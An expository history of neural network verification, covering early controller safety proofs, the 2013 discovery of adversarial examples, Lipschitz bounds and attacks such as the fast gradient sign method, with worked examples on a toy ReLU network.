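# How adversarial examples turned neural network verification toward local robustness

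## Networks, specifications and the two answers a verifier can give

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network meets some requirement on every input in a stated set. Testing checks the network's outputs on only a sample of inputs, while a proof covers the whole set, which is usually infinite.

Before 2013, the few people who attempted such proofs mostly asked whether the output of a small control network stays within safe bounds. Then researchers found that a change too slight for a person to notice could change an image classifier's label, and a second question became prominent: does the label stay the same everywhere in a small neighbourhood of a given image? Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness of this general kind the most-studied correctness property of neural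 networks.

Both questions are more limited than those verification can address for ordinary software. A programmer who writes a factorial routine can prove that it computes the factorial, because mathematics defines the factorial. Nobody has such a definition for "this picture shows a cat", and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people train a network to do the task. People therefore have to choose partial properties to prove instead.

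### Networks, classifiers and controllers

A feed-forward network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds fixed constants (the biases), and passes each result through a simple non-linear function, the activation. In symbols, layer i computes

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input, W_i holds the weights, b_i the biases, and σ is the activation. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards, when they are constants.

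The relevant activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is "on" when it passes a positive input through unchanged and "off" when it replaces a negative input with zero. Without activations, a stack of layers would compute a single linear function. ReLUs make the network piecewise linear. Its input space divides into linear regions, and within each region every ReLU keeps the same on-or-off state, so the whole network computes a single linear function there.

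A classifier outputs one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a 28-by-28 grid of greyscale pixels. The network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

A controller's output is an action, or a quantity that determines one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks take in measurements such as the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and they score a handful of possible advisories. Formally, this closely resembles classification, but in practice the inputs are easier to specify. No one can write down the set of all images that show a 7, but a controller has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and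 an engineer can write down the range in which a speed or a distance will fall.

### How far apart two images are

"Neighbourhood" needs a measure of distance. Three are in common use, and Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define them all on the list of differences between corresponding pixels:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences.
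- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single absolute difference.

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 distances can rank two images differently by how close they are to an original. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4. Turning one black pixel fully white, like a speck of dust, gives a distance of 1 under all three. The brightened image is therefore closer to the original than the speckled one under L-infinity, but farther under L2 and L1.

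The set of all inputs within distance epsilon of a given input x* is the epsilon-ball around x*. Under L-infinity this ball is a box, because each pixel can change by up to epsilon independently. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, note that L-infinity and L1 are common choices because they lead to linear constraints, which solvers handle well. The norm is therefore chosen partly for convenience. Huang and colleagues say that a distance should ideally reflect how similar two inputs look to a person. A norm chosen for convenience or by custom may not do this.

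### Two kinds of specification

Liu and colleagues put the general verification problem in one line: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. Controller safety fits this directly:

for all x in the input range, f(x) lies in the safe set.

Albarghouthi gives an example from the ACAS Xu networks, which recommend the action with the lowest score. If the intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and slow while the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. It takes an aviation expert to know that this requirement is sensible. Albarghouthi adds that even an expert may miss corner cases, and that he and a number of other verification researchers think specification is harder than verification.

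Local robustness has a different shape:

for all x in the epsilon-ball around x*, label(x) = label(x*).

Local robustness is logically a special case of the first form, where X is the epsilon-ball around x* and Y is the set of outputs in which the score of x*'s label beats every other score. A tool that can settle one kind of query can often settle the other, but the specifications come from different sources. Somebody who understands the aircraft or robot has to write the safety specification for its controller. A researcher needs only an image, a norm and a radius to specify local robustness, and can therefore produce ten thousand specifications from a test set in an afternoon without knowing anything about the images. Each specification covers only the inputs near one image.

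An adversarial example is an input very close to a correctly classified one that the network classifies differently. If it lies in the epsilon-ball around that input, it is a counterexample to local robustness. The formula above only compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that misclassifies an image of a 7 as a 1 still satisfies the formula if it labels every input in the ball a 1. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) rules this out by requiring every input in the ball to get the true label of x*. The two definitions are equivalent when the network classifies x* correctly.

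Local robustness is a yes-or-no property, and it depends on epsilon. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, turned it into a measurement, the pointwise robustness

rho(f, x*) = inf { epsilon ≥ 0 : f is not locally robust at x* with radius epsilon }.

Rho is the distance from x* to the nearest input with a different label. Local robustness holds at radii below rho and fails at radii above it. The infimum (the greatest lower bound) handles the case where two labels tie exactly on the boundary.

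### Attacks, verifiers and their answers

An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. A failed search is only weak evidence that none exist, because the attack may have missed them.

Given a specification, a verifier either proves the property for every input in the region or returns an input that violates it. A proof at radius epsilon shows that rho is at least epsilon, and a counterexample at distance d shows that rho is at most d.

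A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, besides being sound, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set is safe, so is the exact one, but if part of the larger set is unsafe, that part may lie outside the exact set, so the verifier must return "unknown".

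*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), sets out the scoring rules for the field's annual competition. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must support its claim, because it can show the input. Even this check can be inconclusive when the input lies almost on the boundary between two labels. Verification algorithms mostly assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so the label of such an input can depend on the software that runs the network.

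### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input number x, two ReLUs and two labels, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x + 4)
- score of A = h2
- score of B = 1 + 5·h1

The first ReLU switches on at x = 1 and the second at x = −4, and these two points cut the line into three linear pieces.

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
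| below −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −4 to 1 | 0 | x + 4 | x + 4 | 1 | x + 3 |
| above 1 | x − 1 | x + 4 | x + 4 | 5x − 4 | 8 − 4x |

The label is A wherever the gap in the last column is positive. At x* = 0 the gap is 3, so the label is A. We can find where the label changes by solving each piece separately. On the left piece the gap is always −1, so the label is B. On the middle piece the gap, x + 3, reaches zero at x = −3, and on the right piece the gap, 8 − 4x, reaches zero at x = 2. The label is therefore A strictly between −3 and 2, and B beyond those points. The nearer change is at distance 2, on a different piece from x*, so the pointwise robustness at x* = 0 is exactly 2. With a single input number, the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances all equal |x − x*|, so the choice of norm makes no difference.

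Both kinds of specification can be applied to this network. A controller-style query might be "for all x from −5 to 0, the score of A lies between 0 and 4", which is true. A local robustness query fixes x* = 0 and a value of epsilon. The property holds at epsilon = 1.5 but fails at epsilon = 2.5. One counterexample is x = 2.2, where A scores 6.2 and B scores 7. An attack that tried only points to the left of zero would miss such counterexamples, because the label stays A down to −2.5.

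The toy example also shows how a sound verifier can return "unknown". Suppose a tool computes only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. At epsilon = 1, it finds that h2 is at least 3 and h1 is zero, so A scores at least 3 and B scores exactly 1, which proves the property. At epsilon = 1.5, it finds that A scores at least 2.5 and B at most 3.5. These ranges overlap, so the tool returns "unknown" even though the property is true. A's lowest score occurs at x = −1.5 and B's highest at x = 1.5, so no single input produces both, but the ranges don't record which input produces each score.

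### Why exact checking grows exponentially

Going through the pieces one at a time gave the exact answer, and the method works for any ReLU network. Once the on-or-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function. The condition that each ReLU is in its assumed state is then a linear inequality, and so is the condition that a given rival label scores at least as high. With an L-infinity or L1 ball, finding the closest input that meets these conditions is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently. The smallest distance across all on-off patterns and rival labels is rho.

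The difficulty is that each ReLU has two states, so n ReLUs have up to 2^n patterns. Katz and colleagues describe giving the problem to an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied), with each ReLU written as a choice between its two states. In the worst case the solver splits the problem into 2^n sub-problems, and they report seeing this behaviour in practice as well. Their ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so the worst case is about 2 × 10^90 sub-problems.

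Not every pattern need occur. The toy network has two ReLUs and four conceivable patterns but only three pieces, because no x is both above 1 and below −4. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the classical count for one hidden layer of m ReLUs on d inputs with generic weights:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For m = 2 and d = 1 this is 1 + 2 = 3. For 300 ReLUs in a single layer on five inputs, the number of inputs in ACAS Xu, it comes to about 20 billion, which is enormous but nowhere near 10^90. When there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, however, the sum is the full 2^m. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs, so a hidden layer of a few hundred ReLUs can realise every pattern there is. On this count the move from controllers to images made exact checking much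 harder, even with the number of ReLUs held constant.

Deeper networks can in principle have even more regions, but Hanin and Rolnick show that typical ones have far fewer than the maximum. In their MNIST experiments, they counted regions on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space and found roughly half the square of the number of neurons. For three layers of 20 ReLUs, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with 2^60 theoretically possible on/off patterns. The count changed little during training. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a two-dimensional slice, and an epsilon-ball around an image has hundreds of dimensions.

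A small epsilon helps more, because only the regions that meet the ball matter and a ReLU that cannot switch inside the ball needs no case split. In the toy network with epsilon = 0.5, neither ReLU can switch, so the verifier has only one linear piece to check. How small the ball must be depends on the network. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that, before training, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

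Even a cleverer algorithm probably couldn't avoid the blow-up in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, studied whether some input that meets given linear constraints leads to an output that meets others, which is the general form of the search for a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It stays NP-complete even with one hidden layer and one output. Katz and colleagues had already claimed NP-completeness, but they proposed guessing the offending input and checking it, without showing that such an input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, then use a linear program to find the input. They also show that the difficulty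 comes from the ReLUs, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs there are.

Verification usually takes less work than the worst case because modern complete verifiers bound many patterns at once and so skip most of them. They still run out of time on some queries. Ladner and colleagues report a trial on six small-image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. The verifier that won the 2026 competition had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local robustness queries. It left 2,994 of them unsettled, about 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent for one of the networks.

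## Controller safety before 2013: small networks with bounded outputs

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) used an automated verifier to check a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm. The network had three hidden neurons. They knew of no earlier formal verification of a learned function.

Interest in the problem was older and came mostly from aviation. Leofante, Narodytska, Pulina and Tacchella, in their 2018 survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, trace it to work by Zakrzewski in 2001 and by Pullum and colleagues in 2007. Zakrzewski studied a network's accuracy and had an analytical method for it, but no algorithm that takes a network and a property and decides whether the property holds.

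### A robot arm and its safe range

The arm was a Unimate PUMA 500, a manipulator with six rotating joints that was common in factories. The network takes in the six joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis, in metres. It is a controller only in a loose sense, because it models the arm for the system that does the steering.

Pulina and Tacchella trained the network on 141 examples from a simulator. In all of them the tip lay within 0.35 m of the centre of the workspace along that axis, which was the range they considered safe. They then asked whether the network could ever predict a position outside it:

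for all x in I, ν(x) lies in [l, h].

Here ν is the network, I is the whole input domain (one interval for each of the six joint angles), and l and h are the output bounds, ideally −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The paper writes the angle intervals only as symbols.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, Pulina and Tacchella measured a root-mean-square error of 2.4 cm and a maximum error of 12.3 cm. But their verifier, NeVer, found joint angles for which the network's prediction fell outside the safe range. They widened the range until NeVer could prove that every prediction stayed within it. The proof failed at ±0.55 m and succeeded at ±0.575 m, a range 64 per cent wider than the one they wanted. For one input found during the search, the network predicted 0.484 m where the simulator gave 0.17 m. That error of 31 cm is two and a half times the maximum in cross-validation.

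### Why the network had to be so small

The hidden neurons in this network use the logistic function instead of ReLU. This function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains such functions, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with a row of boxes, each of width p. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box, and a box p/4 high is tall enough to contain that section of the curve.

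A network built from these boxes outputs a range instead of a number, and the range always includes the real network's output, so the method is sound. If the range goes outside the bounds, NeVer runs the real network on the input that caused the violation. If the real output also breaks the bounds, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise the alarm was false, and NeVer divides p by 1.1 and tries again with finer boxes.

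Finer boxes give the solver more cases to consider. Pulina and Tacchella measured the cost on an easy query, with bounds of ±0.65 m, for the same three hidden neurons each time:

| Box width p | Variables in the encoding | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Each added neuron multiplies the number of cases, by two for a ReLU and by the number of boxes for a logistic neuron. From the definition of the boxes, the sloping part of the curve needs about 8 of them at p = 0.5 and about 2,700 at p = 0.005. Three neurons with 2,700 boxes each allow up to about 20 billion combinations. A good solver skips nearly all of them, but a hidden layer of a hundred such neurons was far too large for solvers to handle.

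Starting with coarse boxes kept running times down to seconds and produced false alarms that Pulina and Tacchella could use. They reasoned that an input that causes a false alarm in the coarse model may reveal a weakness in the real network, so they added these inputs to the training data, labelled with the network's own answers, and retrained. This narrowed the provable range from ±0.575 m to ±0.45 m. When they used the simulator's correct answers instead, adding two inputs narrowed it to ±0.355 m. Ten comparison networks, each trained with a random input in place of the second one, reached only ±0.40 m to ±0.56 m. In some cases, however, retraining left NeVer unable to confirm a bound it had proved before.

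### Solver tests and a balancing pole

Pulina and Tacchella next used their networks to test SMT solvers. After a first comparison in 2011, they published an extensive evaluation (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012) and presented network verification to solver developers as an outstanding challenge. The solvers handled networks with at most about 20 hidden neurons, and Leofante and colleagues concede that the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks that came later.

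These tests included a new robot-arm network. According to Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, it takes in joint positions and velocities and predicts the forces and torques inside the arm. This was a more sensible job for a network than the 2010 task of finding the position of the arm's tip, which Kuper points out can be calculated from the joint angles by adding vectors, without any learning.

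In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) studied a network that controls a cart on a rail with a pole loosely attached on top. The network must push the cart to a given part of the rail without letting the pole fall. It takes four inputs (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and outputs the force to apply. It has two hidden layers of logistic neurons, though Scheibler and colleagues do not state how many neurons these contain.

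A bound on the output would be useless here. The network's output neuron is logistic, so the force always lies between 0 and 1 on the network's scale, and a force in that range can still topple the pole. Scheibler and colleagues therefore considered two properties of the cart and pole. The simpler one was which states the system can reach from a given range of starting states, and the harder one was whether it can reach a particular set of states.

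Answering either question requires a model of the physics as well as the network, with a fresh copy of both for every 20-millisecond step. The team gave the resulting formulas to iSAT3, a solver that handles exponentials and cosines, with a limit of 15 minutes per query. Within that limit, it could check three steps (60 milliseconds of motion) for the simpler property and two steps (40 milliseconds) for the harder one. The team then built the network and the physics into the solver as single operations, replacing hundreds of small constraints. With this change, the solver checked the simpler property over 500 steps (ten seconds of motion) in 75 seconds, and the harder one over ten steps in under two seconds. Even so, the team judged that only very basic safety properties could be verified.

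Few people worked on this, and they did not always know of each other. iSAT3 is a successor of HySAT, the solver inside NeVer, yet Scheibler and colleagues do not cite Pulina and Tacchella. They do not cite the 2013 paper on adversarial examples either, so the older line of work was still continuing independently of it.

### Where the bounds came from

Pulina and Tacchella list quantities for which an out-of-range output is unacceptable: the reach of an industrial arm, the percentage of a component in a mixture, the dose of a drug. These limits are known before the network is built, because they follow from the machine, the recipe or the patient. As in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 2017, the inputs are limited too, since a joint turns only so far and a rail has two ends. A proof over those input ranges therefore covers every situation the network will meet.

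The properties were weak, however. A network that always outputs 0 would satisfy the robot-arm property. Kuper found such range checks "kind of boring", since a programmer can get the same guarantee by clipping any output that exceeds the limit. That is a fair objection to the property, but clipping would not have fixed the network. It would have changed the prediction of 0.484 m to 0.35 m, which is within the safe range but still 18 cm from the true value. The failed proofs revealed large errors that testing had missed, which was arguably more useful than the bound itself.

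### What the 2010 paper actually proved

Later writers disagree about which property Pulina and Tacchella verified. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, credit them with the first system for showing that a network's output class is constant across a chosen neighbourhood. Kwiatkowska, one of the developers of the 2016 verifier DLV, lists Pulina and Tacchella's paper in lecture slides as a reduction of safety to linear arithmetic constraints. The DLV team describes the property more fully as requiring every input in one region to have its output in another region.

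The original paper supports the DLV team. Its network outputs a single number in metres rather than a class, and Pulina and Tacchella treat the task as regression. The property applies to every x in the input domain, not just those in a neighbourhood. Leofante and colleagues, who include Pulina and Tacchella, also classify the 2010 property as global invariance and put local properties in a separate category.

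Goodfellow and Papernot describe a check that Pulina and Tacchella did not perform in 2010, although the method could have done it with small changes, since local robustness is a special case of an input-output property. Goodfellow and Papernot were writing about robustness to adversarial examples, and they say that all the verification systems they discuss check only whether the class stays constant near a point. It seems that by 2017 this question had become so standard that two experts read it into an earlier paper about a different question.

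The accounts of the network's size are easier to reconcile. The network has six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. That makes ten neurons if the inputs count, as they do for Pulina and Tacchella, and four if they don't. Goodfellow and Papernot's "less than a dozen hidden units" is correct but imprecise. The DLV team says the network has six neurons, three of them hidden, but the six is probably the number of inputs.

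### Local properties before adversarial examples

The idea of a local property predates 2013. Urban's lecture slides, *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, link both safety and stability to goals that Kurd set out for neural networks in 2003. Stability, which here means that perturbing the input does not change the prediction, was a goal with no verifier to check it.

Pulina and Tacchella went further in their solver tests. Leofante and colleagues report that the 2012 paper extended the original work to other properties, including local invariance and global sensitivity. Kuper, after what the post calls a quick glance at the paper, describes a property named "local safety": if an input is close to one of the training examples, the output should be close to that example's output. In symbols, for a training input x_i with correct output y_i, this would be roughly

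for all x within δ of x_i, ν(x) lies within ε of y_i.

This has almost the same logical form as local robustness. A verifier for questions of this form therefore existed before researchers began asking about local robustness, at least for networks with a few tens of neurons.

The difference is in what the property requires of the output. Local safety needs a tolerance ε, and choosing it means deciding how large an error in force or torque is acceptable, which again takes somebody who knows the arm. Labels need no tolerance, because two labels are either the same or different. Pulina and Tacchella's networks still output physical quantities, where a modest change is normal and often correct. Kuper, reading their work in 2016, could not see how to define safety for an image classifier, and suggested that something like local safety might be a good place to start.

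## The 2013 discovery and the specification it supplied

When Kuper wondered what safety could mean for an image classifier, a usable answer had been in print for at least two years. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to know what trained networks had learned, and were not trying to verify anything. Part of the paper is about what individual hidden neurons respond to, and the rest is about how small a change to an image can change its label.

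Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks violate an assumption that many people in the field held without stating it. The assumption was that a classifier that works well should give a high probability of the correct class to every input within some small radius of a training image. The team thought this reasonable for vision, because an imperceptible change does not normally alter what a picture shows.

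### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Take an image x, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and pick a label l that the network f does not give it. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here r is the list of changes to the pixels and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 length. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so x + r is still a valid image. A solution gives the closest image to x that the network labels l.

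Szegedy and colleagues described the exact computation as hard in general and did not attempt it. The trouble comes from the condition f(x + r) = l. The inputs that a network labels l can form an irregular set with several separate pieces, and a search that starts at x and keeps moving downhill may arrive at one piece while another lies closer. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

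minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The loss is low when the network is confident that the label is l, and c sets how heavily the size of r, the change to the image, is penalised. If c is too high, the best r is close to zero and the label stays the same, while a low c lets the label change but may make r larger than necessary. Szegedy et al. minimised the expression for each value of c with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method for smooth functions. They used a line search over c to look for the smallest change that still produced l.

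This procedure would be exact if the loss were convex. A network's loss is generally not convex and has many local minima, so the search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest image labelled l.

### Small changes compared with random noise

In the best-known result, AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, labelled every altered photograph in the published illustration an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the examples at random. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This measure equals the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

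Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in a car detector built on a network trained on ten million YouTube images. Their most detailed measurements come from MNIST, where they measured the average distortion that reduced a network's accuracy on its training images to 0 per cent. The L2 distances in the last column of the table are these averages multiplied by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in each image.

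| MNIST classifier | Test error | Average distortion | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, very strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |

The two networks with hidden layers were by far the most accurate of these, but the search still made them misclassify every image. Its changes were smaller in L2 distance than the 2.8 produced by brightening every pixel by 0.1.

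Random changes did much less damage than adversarial ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers. At a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, people could hardly read the digits, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. Testing a classifier on noisy images would therefore have made the nearest error seem much farther away than it was.

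Szegedy and colleagues also tested the images they had altered for one network on other networks. The 100-neuron network misclassified 20.3 per cent of the images altered for the 200-neuron network, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6 per cent. In another experiment, they trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Adversarial examples for one raised the other's error rate to only 5.9 per cent, but enlarging the changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised it to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of the same size. The failures were therefore not just accidents of a single training run, although most did not transfer at minimal distortion.

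### An early bound on how far the outputs can move

The search can show that an adversarial example exists by finding one, and the same paper contains a calculation that can show there are none. The calculation uses the Lipschitz constant, which *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes loosely as a bound on a function's slope. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d.

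Szegedy and colleagues bounded this constant one layer at a time. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so a layer that computes max(0, Wx + b) can stretch distances only as much as the matrix W does. The largest factor by which W stretches any vector is its operator norm, ‖W‖. For a network of K such layers, the factors multiply:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

They drew the right conclusion for robustness: a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, while a large bound does not show that any exist. One more step turns this into a proof of local robustness. If the list of scores moves by at most L·‖r‖₂, the difference between two scores moves by at most √2·L·‖r‖₂. When the winning score leads its nearest rival by a gap g, the label cannot change at any distance below

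g / (√2·L).

Szegedy and colleagues did not calculate such a radius for any image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gave a formal version that divides each gap between two scores by a Lipschitz constant for that gap.

The radius for AlexNet would have been too small to be useful. The 2013 paper's bounds for the network's eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. If the winning score led by 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the guaranteed radius would be about 0.000009. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee would not cover even the smallest change to one pixel.

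The toy network from the first section shows how the bound loses precision. At x* = 0, A's score exceeds B's by 3, and the true distance to a change of label is 2. The first layer stretches distances by at most √2 and the second by at most 5, so L is at most 7.1 and the score gap can change at a rate of at most 10. The actual gap is x + 3 near zero and 8 − 4x beyond x = 1.

| How the slope of the gap is bounded | Slope | Radius proved at x* = 0 |
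|---|---|---|
| Product of the layer bounds | 10 | 0.3 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 4 | 0.75 |
| Steepest slope within distance 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact solution, piece by piece | – | 2 |

The product is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the change by its maximum at once. This would happen only if the direction each layer stretches most came out as the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU switched off along the way. Even the exact steepest slope is too pessimistic, because it may occur far from the image in question. In the third row, dividing 3 by 1 gives 3, but the local bound on the slope holds only within distance 1, so the proof covers only changes up to that size.

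Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on “Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks”, and two other papers*, had raised this problem at a reading group within a year of the paper's appearance, objecting that the Lipschitz constant is a global property and so does not persuasively explain a local failure. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, explained why the objection matters even for a good classifier. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions and change abruptly between classes. Its global constant would reflect those abrupt changes, making it a poor guide to how the classifier behaves around an image in the middle of a flat region. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, but they derived them only for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation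 required grows rapidly with depth.

There is still a case for global bounds. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* argues that a classifier with a suitable global constant could in principle be provably robust on 95 per cent of samples, at radii far beyond those that other methods could certify in 2018. On this view, the weakness lies in training methods that fail to find such classifiers. That may be right, but it did not help anyone prove properties of existing networks such as AlexNet.

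### Biggio's attack on malware detectors

Szegedy and colleagues were not the first to use gradients to fool a classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and put online in 2017, considered a detector that gives each file a score g(x) and flags it as malicious when the score is not negative. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, their attacker solves

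minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

This formulation minimizes the score g within a fixed radius d_max, whereas Szegedy and colleagues minimized the distance to an input that receives a chosen label. If the true minimum of g is still positive, no sample within d_max evades the detector, which is local robustness for a classifier with two labels.

In one demonstration, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. They allowed each image to change by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of 6.4 per pixel. By following the gradient, they turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled a 7, though it only weakly resembled one.

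Their main application was PDF malware. The detector counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing content might corrupt the file. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first, because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files and the gradient gave the search no direction. Adding a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files solved much of this problem.

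In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace such attacks to 2004 work on spam filters and object to histories that begin with the discovery in deep networks. Researchers outside computer security seem to have often missed this literature. In notes from November 2014, for example, Shalizi suggested that someone should look for adversarial examples against a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

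The two lines of work used distance to mean different things. In the malware study, it stood for the attacker's effort, and an altered file remained malicious because its code still ran. For Szegedy and colleagues, it stood for how visible the change to an image was. A failure caused by an invisible change looked like a mistake about the picture itself, even if nobody was attacking the system.

### Why many tiny changes add up

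Szegedy and colleagues could not explain why adversarial examples exist. They suggested that these inputs might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Taken literally, this comparison conflicts with their own Lipschitz bound. If L is finite and the gap between the scores is positive, every image has a ball around it, possibly very small, that contains no adversarial examples.

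Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Consider a linear score w·x, where w is a list of n weights, and let every input change by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, increase each input that has a positive weight by ε and decrease each input that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = ε·‖w‖₁ = ε·m·n,

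where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights and m is now their average size.

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.05 and each input may change by 0.1. With 10 inputs, the score can rise by only 0.05. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it can rise by 3.9 under the same limit per pixel. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel. For weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.14, 28 times less. This accounts for much of the difference between adversarial changes and Gaussian noise. It also fits the MNIST results for linear classifiers, where a strong weight penalty, which keeps ‖w‖₁ small, increased the distortion the search needed.

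The possible shift grows in proportion to n only if the average weight stays the same size. Models with more inputs often have smaller weights, so the shift may grow more slowly in practice. For example, if the average weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the shift grows in proportion to √n.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to work. People choose ReLUs and similar activations partly because near-linear networks are easier to train. The argument led to a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

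x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss that training tries to reduce, θ is the set of network weights, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. It needs one gradient calculation, while the L-BFGS search needs many. For a linear classifier with two labels, it finds the exact change within the L-infinity ball that does the most damage.

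At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. These changes were less subtle than those of 2013, since moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, about four times the average the earlier search needed. The attack could be much subtler on photographs, where changing each value by 0.007 altered the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to one picture.

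A single step can also go in the wrong direction. In the toy network at x* = 0, A's lead shrinks as x decreases, so the fast gradient sign method moves left. At ε = 2.5, it therefore misses the counterexamples to the right.

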